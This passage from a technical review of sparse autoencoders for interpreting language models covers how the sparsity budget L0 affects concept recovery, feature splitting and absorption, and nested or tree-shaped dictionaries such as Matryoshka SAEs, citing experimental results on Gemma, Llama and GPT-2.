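Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens for each SAE. On Llama, c had a clear minimum. On Gemma, it was high at low L0s and then almost flat over a wide range. In both models, the elbow, where c starts to climb steeply as L0 falls, was near an L0 of 200. The SAEs also did best near 200 across more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a few latents can classify labelled concepts. Most of the published SAEs they surveyed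 have L0s below 100, which they conclude is too low.

The agreement between the two measures is good evidence that very low L0s do harm, but it does not identify the best L0. On layer 12 of Gemma, F1 scores stayed between about 0.78 and 0.84 across L0s from near zero to 3,000. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) later tested how far such differences can be trusted by training four similar SAE variants from three random starting points each. When the probe could use 16 latents, as it did in the layer 12 results, a different variant scored best for each starting point.

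Sparse probing also does little to penalize large budgets. The probe learns its own cutoff for each latent, so a latent that is active too often can still score well. In Chanin's synthetic tests, latents' directions still matched the true concepts closely at high L0s, but in most designs the latents' accuracy as detectors, which depends on when they are active, declined past a clear optimum. Someone who treats an active latent as a sign that a concept is present may therefore need a lower L0 than the probing results suggest.

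Probing scores are weaker evidence of learned concepts than one might expect. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose encoder or decoder was kept at or near its random starting values. These scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for normal SAEs. A small rise in probing performance near L0 200 could therefore come from something other than cleaner concepts.

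*MedSAE* (2025), which applied SAEs to a model of medical images, provides weak evidence of the same pattern outside language. Sparser SAEs with a good balance between sparsity and reconstruction generally had latents that were more specific to one class, but at very low L0s the latents became less specific again. This is a correlation across training runs, and the suggested explanation, that the SAEs had become too sparse to represent the images well, is tentative.

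### One budget can be too high and too low

On layer 12 of Gemma, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs behaved similarly at low L0 but differently at high L0. Decoder similarity was lowest near an L0 of 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. As L0 rose further, similarity increased much less in JumpReLU SAEs than in BatchTopK SAEs, and the JumpReLU SAEs were much better at sparse probing.

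Separate thresholds could explain this. Suppose one latent scores 2 when its concept is present and at most 0.5 when it is absent. Another scores 10 when its concept is present but as much as 3 when it is absent, because its direction overlaps with those of other common concepts. A shared threshold of 2.5 misses the first concept and produces false positives for the second. Raising the budget lowers the threshold, which helps detect the first concept but adds false positives for the second, and lowering the budget does the opposite. Thresholds of 1 for the first latent and 5 for the second solve both problems, but only JumpReLU can learn them separately.

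BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma showed signs of such a conflict. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly activations project onto the dictionary directions, since latents that contain pieces of many concepts should overlap with almost any activation. At L0s of 10 and 2,000, the projections were widely spread around zero, and at 200 they were closer to zero. At 750, most were closer still, but a separate group had projection values above 10. The researchers suspect that some latents had become cleaner while others had become more mixed.

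As explained earlier, separate thresholds help only when scores are inaccurate or directions overlap, and at least one of these is likely in real SAEs. In the 50-concept toy model, JumpReLU's L0 also stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalties, so the designer didn't have to choose the penalty as precisely. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a newer training method from Anthropic. In this method, unlike in the original JumpReLU, gradients also pass through the threshold to the encoder. The training method, as well as the separate thresholds, could therefore explain the better results.

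### How far the result carries

In the toy models, the right budget gives the right concepts because the concepts are linear and mostly perpendicular, and the SAE usually has one latent for each. *SynthSAEBench* tests harder conditions, with a true L0 of 34 and SAEs that have 4,096 latents for 16,384 concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0s from 15 to 45. The best F1 at any L0 was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained on labelled examples. As L0 rose, latents missed fewer occurrences of their concepts but produced more false positives, so choosing an L0 on this data is more about balancing these two kinds of mistake than finding one correct value. An L0 of 25, below the true 34, worked well for most designs, as the experiment with 25 latents would predict.

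Korznikov and colleagues got a worse result with 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions. The concepts occurred independently, with an average of 20 per input, and each SAE had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When all concepts were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts, with BatchTopK finding only three. Top-K recovered 99.9%, although it always used 20 latents and the number of concepts varied between inputs. When some concepts were far more common than others, Top-K recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most frequent concepts.

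A correct average is therefore not enough, and an adaptive budget can do much worse than a fixed one. Korznikov and colleagues attribute Top-K's success to its strict limit, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. The concepts they used were also independent, so mixing them would have helped Top-K little on inputs with many concepts. Concepts in language are correlated, so Top-K's advantage may not carry over. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui et al. (2026) find from theory that SAEs generally fail to recover the true concepts unless those concepts are extremely sparse. They propose changing the weights in the reconstruction loss, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose changing the budget.

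The evidence from language models also covers only a few layers of two models, with about one and two billion parameters, so it doesn't support recommending an L0 of 200 for larger models or other dictionary sizes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso advise using decoder similarity mainly to rule out L0s that are clearly too low, and combining it with probing where labelled data exists. Finding the elbow requires training a series of SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting L0 automatically during a single run, starting high and following the slope of decoder similarity downwards. This worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models, because the curve is shallow near the best L0 and the similarity responds to a change in L0 only after many training steps.

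## Why are concepts split and absorbed, and what part does the budget play?

Many concepts are nested, so that a specific one never occurs without a broader one. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, and every dog is an animal. Nesting is an extreme form of the correlation that makes latents mix, as described in the previous section. The specific latent can include the directions of both concepts, so an SAE can reconstruct the activation perfectly without activating the broad latent. This uses one active latent instead of two, so training under a tight budget favors it.

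### Splitting

Feature splitting occurs when several narrow latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent from a smaller SAE. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text within base64. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as the case where the inputs that activate the broad latent are roughly the union of those that activate the narrow ones, and the narrow sets hardly overlap. We can therefore recover the original base64 detector by checking whether any of the three latents is active.

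Splitting can also produce latents that combine concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one latent for each colour and each shape has six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary with one latent for each combination has nine, and only one is active. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it contains no new information and has no latent for "blue". Half as many latents are active, although the input still contains two concepts.

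More latents can lower the loss even when their directions are arbitrary. Shi and colleagues describe a distribution, from work by Makelov and colleagues, on which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two latents.

### The missing S in "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified a more troublesome form of splitting, which they named feature absorption. They studied first letters because the correct answer is known for every token. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples, such as "mirth has the first letter: M", and then asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they also trained a linear probe to detect from the activation on that word whether it began with that letter. They compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's published set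 of SAEs, using dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

In one of these SAEs, from layer 3 with an average L0 of 59, a latent seemed to represent "starts with S". It had an F1 of 0.81 but was inactive on "short", a token that the probe classified correctly and the model could spell. A latent that responded to variants of the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but it activated about five times as strongly. It therefore supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

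Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model used this component. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, and no other latent had a comparable effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the latent before zeroing it, so the model was relying on the "starts with S" information inside the "short" latent.

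### How the absorption metric works

To measure how common this is, the researchers repeated a version of the test for every letter:

1. Find the main latents for the letter with a sparse probe. Another latent joins the group if it raises the F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are inactive. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
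3. Estimate each latent's effect on the model's answer, measured as the score for the correct letter minus the average score for the other 25.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly.

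Step 1 keeps ordinary splitting out of the count. In a layer 0 SAE, for example, one latent activated on words starting with lowercase "l" and another on those starting with capital "L". Adding the second latent raised the F1 by about 0.08, while each further latent added less than 0.01. The first two latents both count as main latents, so a token that activates either one is not counted as a miss.

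Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones and their own L1 and Top-K SAEs on smaller models. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption. None classified first letters as well as the linear probes did. At low L0, the first-letter latents were usually right when active but missed many cases. At high L0, they missed fewer but produced more false positives. The average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, although the best value varied by letter. These values are well below the L0 of 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later favoured, based partly on sparse probing, which penalises false positives less.

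The metric probably underestimates absorption. It ignores cases where several latents share the broad direction or where the main latent is still weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of 26, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer. However, a rate measured on letters may not carry over to looser relationships between concepts, because spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy in which a given word always has the same first letter.

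### What absorption saves

Suppose a broad concept occurs alone on 15% of tokens and together with a specific concept on another 5%. The specific concept never occurs alone. The two possible dictionaries then use these numbers of active latents:

| Dictionary | Broad concept alone (15%) | Both concepts (5%) | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Specific latent also carries the broad direction | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

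Both dictionaries reconstruct every token perfectly, so any objective that penalizes active latents favours the one with absorption, which activates fewer. *C²R* (2026) attributes this to these objectives scoring each token separately. Nothing in the loss rewards a latent for responding to its concept consistently across tokens.

Chanin and colleagues prove the result for the L1 penalty by moving gradually from one dictionary to the other. Let f₁ be the broad direction and f₂ the specific one, perpendicular and both at strength 1, and let δ be the degree of absorption. The specific latent writes f₂ + δf₁. The encoder of the broad latent subtracts δ times the specific concept, so this latent has an activation of 1 − δ when both concepts are present. The reconstruction is then

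(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

whatever the value of δ. The sum of the two activations falls from 2 to 1 as δ goes from 0 to 1, so the average L1 penalty falls in step with the table, from 0.25λ to 0.20λ. The proof lets the specific latent's direction grow longer, which most SAEs forbid. With its length fixed at one, the latent must be active at √2 instead of 1, and the average only falls to about 0.22λ. The saving is smaller, but the slope still favours absorption from the start.

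Perfect reconstruction also requires the two concepts' strengths to stay in proportion. In a toy model with four concepts, Chanin and colleagues let the broad concept's strength vary. The specific latent took over most of the broad direction, and the broad latent became a weak correction. The broad latent's activation was 0.22 when both concepts had a strength of 1, 0.12 when the broad concept's strength fell to 0.90, and zero at 0.75. So a broad latent can be active on the right tokens but far too weakly. Absorption was also partial when the specific concept occurred alone 5% of the time.

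### What each selection rule rewards

The proof covers L1, but the same saving has a different value under the newer rules. The argument below is based on the objectives, not on results from trained SAEs.

JumpReLU's L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for every active latent, so full absorption always lowers the penalty by 0.05λ per token in the example, however low the average L0 already is. Partial absorption doesn't lower it, because a broad latent at half strength still counts as one active latent. If λ = 0.04, the threshold in the simple case is √λ = 0.2, so the broad latent turns off only once δ exceeds 0.8. Below that point the loss is flat, so an SAE that had already learned separate latents would have no gradient towards absorption, whereas an L1 penalty would create one. But early in training, before the latents are accurate, an SAE could still settle into the absorbed solution.

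In a Top-K SAE, absorption reduces error only on tokens that hold more than k concepts. For example, if k = 2 and a token holds "starts with S", "short" and "noun", each at strength 1, a dictionary with a separate latent for each concept has to drop one, for an error of 1. A dictionary whose "short" latent also includes "starts with S" can fit all three without error. On a token that holds only the first two concepts, both dictionaries have zero error, so absorption doesn't help. But the SAE uses the same encoder for all tokens, so absorption learned on tokens with more than k concepts can also stop the "starts with S" latent from firing on tokens with fewer.

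With BatchTopK, another token in the batch can use the place that absorption saves. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, the example frees about 205 places, which go to the highest scores that would otherwise have been left out. Absorption on an uncrowded token therefore helps as long as some other token in the batch has too few latents. The gain disappears once the average budget covers every concept.

One experiment is consistent with this account but does not fully test it. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with an average budget of 2 on 12 concepts and found clear absorption, although there was no sparsity penalty. The broad concept was present on 40% of inputs, the specific one on 60% of those, and each of the other ten on 15% of all inputs. The true L0 was therefore 0.4 + 0.24 + 1.5 = 2.14, slightly more than the budget. Absorbing the broad concept lowers the required L0 by 0.24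 to 1.90, which is within the budget.

A better test would train all three designs on the same data with a range of budgets or penalties, starting both from random weights and from the correct dictionary. If the reasoning is right, absorption under BatchTopK should fade once the budget passes 2.14. Under Top-K, it should persist as long as a substantial share of inputs contain more than k concepts. Under an L0 penalty, it should depend heavily on the starting point.

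Such a test is worth running before trusting the argument, because training does not always reach the solution an objective favours. For an exact L1 objective with two nested concepts, the best dictionary is known to have one latent for the broad concept and one for the two combined. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, looked for such merged latents in 200 SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on 256 concepts in 64 dimensions. None contained one, even when every concept belonged to a nested pair, and none recovered the full set of concepts. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the share of latents active was 10 to 28 times the share of concepts present, and most concepts had no closely matching latent. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with ordinary small batches, gave the same result. However, this setting was much more crowded than the toy models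 that show absorption, and the study did not test Top-K or JumpReLU designs.

### When a whole family collapses

A tight budget can also remove the specific latents and leave only the broad one. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates when this gives a lower loss. In its model, each member of a family, such as apple or pear in the family of fruit, has the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is the shared parent direction, rᵢ is a perpendicular direction particular to that member, and α sets how distinctive the members are. If k members are present at once (here k is not the budget), the activation is kv plus α times the sum of their particular directions.

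One way to encode this is with a separate latent for each member, which gives no error and costs λk under an L0 penalty. The other is with a single latent for v, which costs only λ but loses all the particular directions, for an error of α²k. The single latent is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

When three members are present and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. At λ = 0.3, the loss is 0.9 with separate latents and 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.05 with the parent latent, so the members keep separate latents. At λ = 0.5, the losses are 1.5 and 1.25, so the family collapses into the parent latent. The threshold falls towards α² as more members are present. With only one member, there is no threshold, because the parent latent doesn't reduce the number of active latents and still has an error. That limits how directly the formula applies to single words, since a token like "apple" would normally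 contain one fruit.

HiPACE's collapse differs from absorption as Chanin and colleagues measure it. In the collapse, the parent survives but the distinctions between its members disappear, whereas in the case of "short", the specific latent survives and the broad one misses part of its concept. Zhang and colleagues make this distinction and note that their theorem does not predict which latents skip part of a concept.

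On synthetic data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings, but this check compared the losses of the two encodings directly and involved no training. Among trained Top-K SAEs, 12 of 16 switched within one budget step of the prediction. The evidence from language models is less direct. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test on Pythia-160m that required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the estimated threshold and how often a family's members shared the same top latent, but the correlation was +0.41. They traced much of this to family size, which affects both quantities, and developed a new measure based on the dictionary's directions. On held-out families, it gave correlations of −0.605 and −0.914 at two layers, which randomly assembled families did not reproduce. This supports a link between family structure and the dictionary but does not confirm the threshold,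 because these SAEs used Top-K, which has no λ, and the estimate used the size of the family in place of the number of members present.

### A finer description or an error?

Whether splitting is an error depends on what the SAE is supposed to recover. Separate latents for capital and lowercase "L" are a legitimate finer description, and a more useful one for some purposes. The failure of the "starts with S" latent to fire on "short" is harder to justify, because the language model still used the "starts with S" direction on that token. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that merged latents are errors only relative to a stated target, since a model may itself merge concepts that occur together.

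Leask and colleagues ask whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, which they call stitching. In an SAE with 1,536 latents on GPT-2 Small, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768, including one that responded to "make sure". Adding latents without a close match generally improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so it had been missing information. Adding latents with a close match generally made reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. Replacing the smaller SAE's latents with their counterparts from the larger one usually improved reconstruction and lowered L0.

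To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of a first one, which had 49,152 latents. This meta-SAE split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. If those parts are concepts in the language model, a single "Einstein" latent reduces the number of active latents by several, just as "short" reduces it by one. GPT-4o-mini correctly chose which of five latents matched a set of parts 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may also contain something that its parts don't capture.

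Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives canonical units, and they advise choosing a size to suit the task. But their data do not separate the effect of size from that of the budget. Their SAEs on GPT-2 Small grew 128-fold, from 768 to 98,304 latents, while average L0 rose only from 35 to 44. If the larger dictionaries added concepts that the smaller ones lacked, they needed more active latents to represent them separately, and they may have combined concepts because they had too few.

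### Do broad concepts return with a larger budget?

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the idea of atomic concepts. They prove, under assumptions about how concepts combine, that larger dictionaries recover more of the same set of concepts, starting with the most common. The proof requires the right sparsity. It also covers nested concepts, so a large enough SAE should have latents for both the broad and the specific ones.

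Their example uses three concepts, "pet", "dog" and "cat", to show how the number of latents and the budget interact. A single latent for all three has a direction that is mostly "pet" with a little of the other two, and it is active on every pet. With two latents, the best choice is one for "pet plus dog" and one for "pet plus cat", so no latent is active on all pets. With three, each concept can have its own latent, but a text about a dog then needs two active latents, "pet" and "dog", instead of one. If the budget allows only one active latent, adding more latents does not restore a latent for "pet".

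Peng and colleagues trained Top-K SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector, and raised k from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. The latents for words starting with "a" behaved as the example predicts. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning on which the broad "a" latent was active, for the SAEs trained on Gemini's embedding model:

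| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each contained part of the "a" direction, just as the "short" latent contained part of "starts with S". When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same k as the largest, the dip in the broad latent's performance disappeared. This result is the best evidence so far that the budget causes the gaps, and it fits the argument that Top-K rewards absorption only when k is too small.

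Splitting was also less widespread than the earlier examples suggest. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45°, so some matches may be loose. Nobody has repeated the study on token activations, where Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs. Applying their absorption metric to token-level SAEs while raising width and k together would show whether the two results conflict.

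A larger budget does not always reduce splitting. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) examines a design that selects blocks of latents instead of single ones, so that one block can represent a concept with several dimensions. Raising k from 4 to 8 made recovery worse, and at 8 every concept was split across several blocks. Surplus places may have caused this, as in the "Canada" example with a limit of six. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that an SAE with low error must also split a concept with several dimensions when the budget is too small, which agrees with the earlier result from Lubana and colleagues. Since concepts differ in dimension, one value of k can cause both kinds of splitting in the same SAE. The next section covers nested and tree-shaped dictionaries, which are meant to protect broad concepts through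 their structure instead of the budget.

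## Do nested and tree-shaped dictionaries keep broad concepts intact?

Nested dictionaries keep far more broad latents intact than flat ones, but their reconstructions are slightly less accurate. They change the loss so that turning off a broad latent raises the error even when a specific latent could compensate. The best-known design is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) developed in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* to counter splitting and absorption.

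### Nested prefixes and a summed loss

A Matryoshka SAE has one encoder and one dictionary whose latents are in a fixed order. The designer chooses several prefix sizes, such as the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, and so on up to the whole dictionary. A training step works as follows:

1. The encoder scores all the latents, and the selection rule decides which are active, just as in an ordinary SAE.
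2. For each prefix, the decoder rebuilds the activation using only the active latents in that prefix.
3. The loss adds up the squared errors of all these reconstructions, along with the usual auxiliary term for dead latents:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

The earliest latents take part in every reconstruction, so they lower the loss most if they represent concepts that apply to many tokens. Later latents only need to add detail.

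The token "short" shows how this protects a broad latent. Suppose its activation is the sum of two perpendicular directions of strength 1, "starts with S" and "short". The small prefix contains the broad "starts with S" latent, and only the full dictionary contains the specific "short" latent. If both latents are active, the small prefix leaves out the "short" direction and has an error of 1, while the full dictionary has no error. If the specific latent absorbs the broad direction and the broad latent is inactive, the full dictionary still has no error, but the small prefix reconstructs nothing and has an error of 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss.

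Nesting penalizes absorption more heavily but doesn't rule it out, because absorption still frees a place in the budget. The penalty grows with the number of prefixes that contain the broad latent but not the specific one. With five prefixes, if the broad latent is in the smallest and the specific one is only in the largest, the extra error counts four times. If the freed place went to another latent found only in the largest prefix, that latent would need a score above 2 to offset the extra error.

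Nesting doesn't protect against absorption when the broad and specific latents first appear in the same prefix, because every prefix contains both or neither, so absorption doesn't worsen any prefix's reconstruction. A first prefix of 2,048 latents has room for many common words as well as the 26 first letters, so some absorption could remain there.

### Nesting leaves the selection rule open

Nesting changes only the loss, so it can be combined with any selection rule. Bussmann and colleagues used ReLU with an L1 penalty in their toy model and BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, and others have used Top-K. The rule selects active latents from the whole dictionary before the decoder separates the prefixes, so all levels share one budget.

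The usual Matryoshka SAE therefore keeps BatchTopK's assumption about how many concepts tokens hold and adds one about how concepts relate. Nesting assumes that some concepts are general enough to usefully describe an activation without the others. Unlike an ordinary BatchTopK loss, the nested loss depends on the order of the latents, but it does not link particular latents, so "poodle" can be active when "dog" is not.

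Isolating the effect of nesting requires comparing SAEs that use the same selection rule. A Matryoshka SAE with BatchTopK differs from an ordinary Top-K SAE in both nesting and selection rule.

### How much absorption it prevents

In the toy model, 20 concepts formed a tree, and each could occur only with its parent. The ordinary SAE's broad latents did not activate when a more specific concept was present. The Matryoshka SAE's broad latents stayed active, and its directions matched the true ones, with only slight overlap.

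Bussmann and colleagues then studied a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not respond to "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for each name and a broad latent that still responded to both.

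The main test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, five prefixes and 500 million training tokens. At an average L0 of 40, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka with BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Both SAEs use BatchTopK, so nesting accounts for the difference. The small loss in reconstruction is expected because absorption reduces the number of latents needed for each token, while a Matryoshka SAE has to use some of its fixed number of active latents for the broad concepts. At larger L0s, the language model's predictions were about as good with either SAE's reconstructions. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train.

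The Matryoshka latents also shared less information with one another. A meta-SAE like the one that split the "Einstein" latent explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions but 42% in the Matryoshka ones. Matryoshka SAEs did better when the researchers removed the latents for one concept and checked whether other concepts remained detectable.

However, the absorption result comes only from tests on first letters. On models trained to play chess and Othello, whose concepts the researchers could list in advance, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs, and slightly worse at high L0s.

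### Tree SAE: a child needs its parent

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, add explicit links between latents. They divide the dictionary into levels and give each latent below the top either a parent from an earlier level or no parent at all. A latent with a parent can be active only if the parent is:

z(child) = its usual value if z(parent) > 0, and 0 otherwise

The loss is the same sum of nested errors as in a Matryoshka SAE. A child can no longer completely absorb its linked parent, because the child can be active only when the parent is. The parent's activation may still be far too weak, since any value above zero allows the child to be active. If a child is linked to an unrelated parent, it misses its own concept whenever that parent is inactive.

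The method learns the links between parent and child latents during training. At intervals, it adds up the reconstruction loss on the tokens where each possible parent is active. A large total suggests that the parent needs more children. To decide how many children each parent should have, the method allots them one at a time, each to the parent with the largest loss per child. It then moves dead child latents, those inactive for more than 10 million tokens, to parents that have too few children. Halfway through training, it removes the parents of latents that are still dead, so that these latents can become active without an active parent.

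Cao and colleagues also question how earlier work identified parent and child latents. The usual test counts one latent as the parent of another if it is nearly always active when the other is. But a latent that is active on a fifth of all tokens can pass as the parent of almost any other latent. In another case, a latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", appeared to be the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was weakly active on those words. Cao and colleagues therefore also train a linear probe to find the direction of the child's concept, and require both latents' directions to align with it.

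The comparison used layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents and L0s from 32 to 80. The Tree, Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs all used Top-K, so the results also show that nesting works with a fixed budget. Both the Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than the ordinary SAEs. The two had similar scores on these measures, but the Tree SAE reconstructed activations better.

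The Tree SAE also had many more parent-child pairs that met both conditions. This advantage is partly built in, since the Tree SAE enforces one condition and its loss encourages the other. Some of its links still failed the second condition. It had more dead latents than the other designs, partly because the researchers applied the auxiliary loss only to the first level, a choice that improved reconstruction.

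### "Corgi" as "dog" plus a remainder

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the hierarchy into the decoder. It starts from work by Park and colleagues on how language models represent categories. They describe the direction for "corgi" as the direction for "dog" plus a second part that distinguishes corgis from other dogs, with the second parts for all the breeds lying in the same low-dimensional space.

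Their hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE, follows this structure. Top-K first selects 32 broad latents. Each broad latent has its own small SAE, which has 16 or 64 specific latents and works in a space of four or eight dimensions. Each small SAE contributes only its highest-scoring latent. The reconstruction is the sum of the broad and specific parts. The loss also includes the error of the broad latents alone, with a weight of 0.1, much as a Matryoshka SAE's loss includes the error of a small prefix.

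On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the H-SAE reconstructed better than a Top-K SAE with the same number of broad latents. But the H-SAE could activate up to 32 specific latents in addition to 32 broad ones, while the Top-K SAE activated only 32 in total, so part of the gain may come from the larger budget. The H-SAE also had less absorption on first letters, and its absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary grew.

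Muchane and colleagues then translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. The English and French sets differed by an average of 8.4 latents in the H-SAE and 9.8 in the Top-K SAE, out of a possible 16, and the other language pairs showed similar gaps. The H-SAE's broad latents therefore depended somewhat less on language, though about half of them still changed in translation.

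### How many concepts does a poodle hold?

A token about a poodle holds "animal", "dog" and "poodle", which is three concepts if every level counts and one if only the most specific does. The synthetic data in *SynthSAEBench* counts every level. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso placed 10,880 of its 16,384 concepts in four-level trees, where a concept can be present only if its parent is. A concept at the bottom of a tree therefore comes with its three ancestors, and all four count. Counting only the most specific concept on each branch would lower the true L0 of 34 without changing the activations.

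The levels make a difference in trained SAEs too. Bussmann and colleagues measured the average number of active latents in each prefix of a Matryoshka SAE:

| Latents in the prefix | Active latents per token |
|---|---|
| 2,304 | 22 |
| 4,608 | 25 |
| 9,216 | 27 |
| 18,432 | 29 |
| 36,864 | 32 |

An average token thus has 32 active latents, and 22 of them, more than two-thirds, are in the first sixteenth of the dictionary. This fits the idea that general concepts occur on more tokens, but these latents also take part in every reconstruction, so training favors their activation more strongly.

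A dictionary that keeps broad concepts separate also needs a larger budget. Suppose a token holds four specific concepts, each with two broader ones above it. The token needs 12 active latents if every concept has its own, but only four if the specific latents absorb the broad directions. A budget that suits an ordinary SAE may therefore be too small for a Matryoshka SAE of the same size, which would encourage mixing. Nobody has measured how much larger the budget should be.

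The hierarchical designs also differ in what they fix:

| Design | Active latents on a token | Division between levels |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka with BatchTopK | Varies around k | Free |
| Matryoshka with Top-K | k | Free |
| Tree SAE | At most k | A set limit for each level |
| H-SAE | Up to 2k | One specific latent for each broad one |

The four-level Tree SAE with a budget of 32 allowed 21, 5, 4 and 2 active latents at its four levels, in order from broad to specific. Cao and colleagues took these numbers from the averages in a Matryoshka SAE. This assumes more than ordinary Top-K does, because it sets the same limits on broad and specific concepts for every token, whether the token is "poodle" or a comma. The H-SAE likewise selects a specific latent for every broad one, even if the token has no such detail. Muchane and colleagues found that these specific latents were only weakly active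 when irrelevant, so how strongly they activate is more informative than how many are active.

### Hedging in the smallest prefixes

Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase feature hedging. Each small prefix is in effect a narrow SAE, and hedging is worst in narrow SAEs.

In the previous section's example, a broad concept occurs alone on 15% of tokens and with a specific one on another 5%. If a prefix has only one latent and that latent matches the broad concept exactly, the average error is 0.05, because the latent misses the specific concept on 5% of tokens. Adding 0.3 of the specific direction to the latent and rescaling lowers the average error to about 0.035, if the SAE has no offset. Reducing the error therefore favors a broad latent that is still active on the right tokens but no longer points in exactly the right direction.

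Hedging could also explain a result in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), which used 20 synthetic concepts arranged in a two-level tree. A Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart, but the latents for children of the same parent pointed partly away from one another. This would happen if the parent latent contained a little of every child, because each child's latent would then have to subtract its siblings' share.

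On the synthetic tree, Costa and colleagues' own design, the matching pursuit SAE described earlier, recovered both levels correctly unless the siblings overlapped strongly. But on GPT-2 Small, Cao and colleagues found that this design had more absorption and splitting than ordinary Top-K.

Chanin and colleagues propose to balance the two errors against each other. Absorption makes the encoder of a broad latent subtract the specific concepts, while hedging makes it add them. If each prefix has its own weight β in the loss,

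loss = β₁‖x − x̂₁‖² + β₂‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + βₙ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

then a weight between the two extremes might cancel both effects. With a weight of zero on every prefix except the full dictionary, the design is an ordinary SAE.

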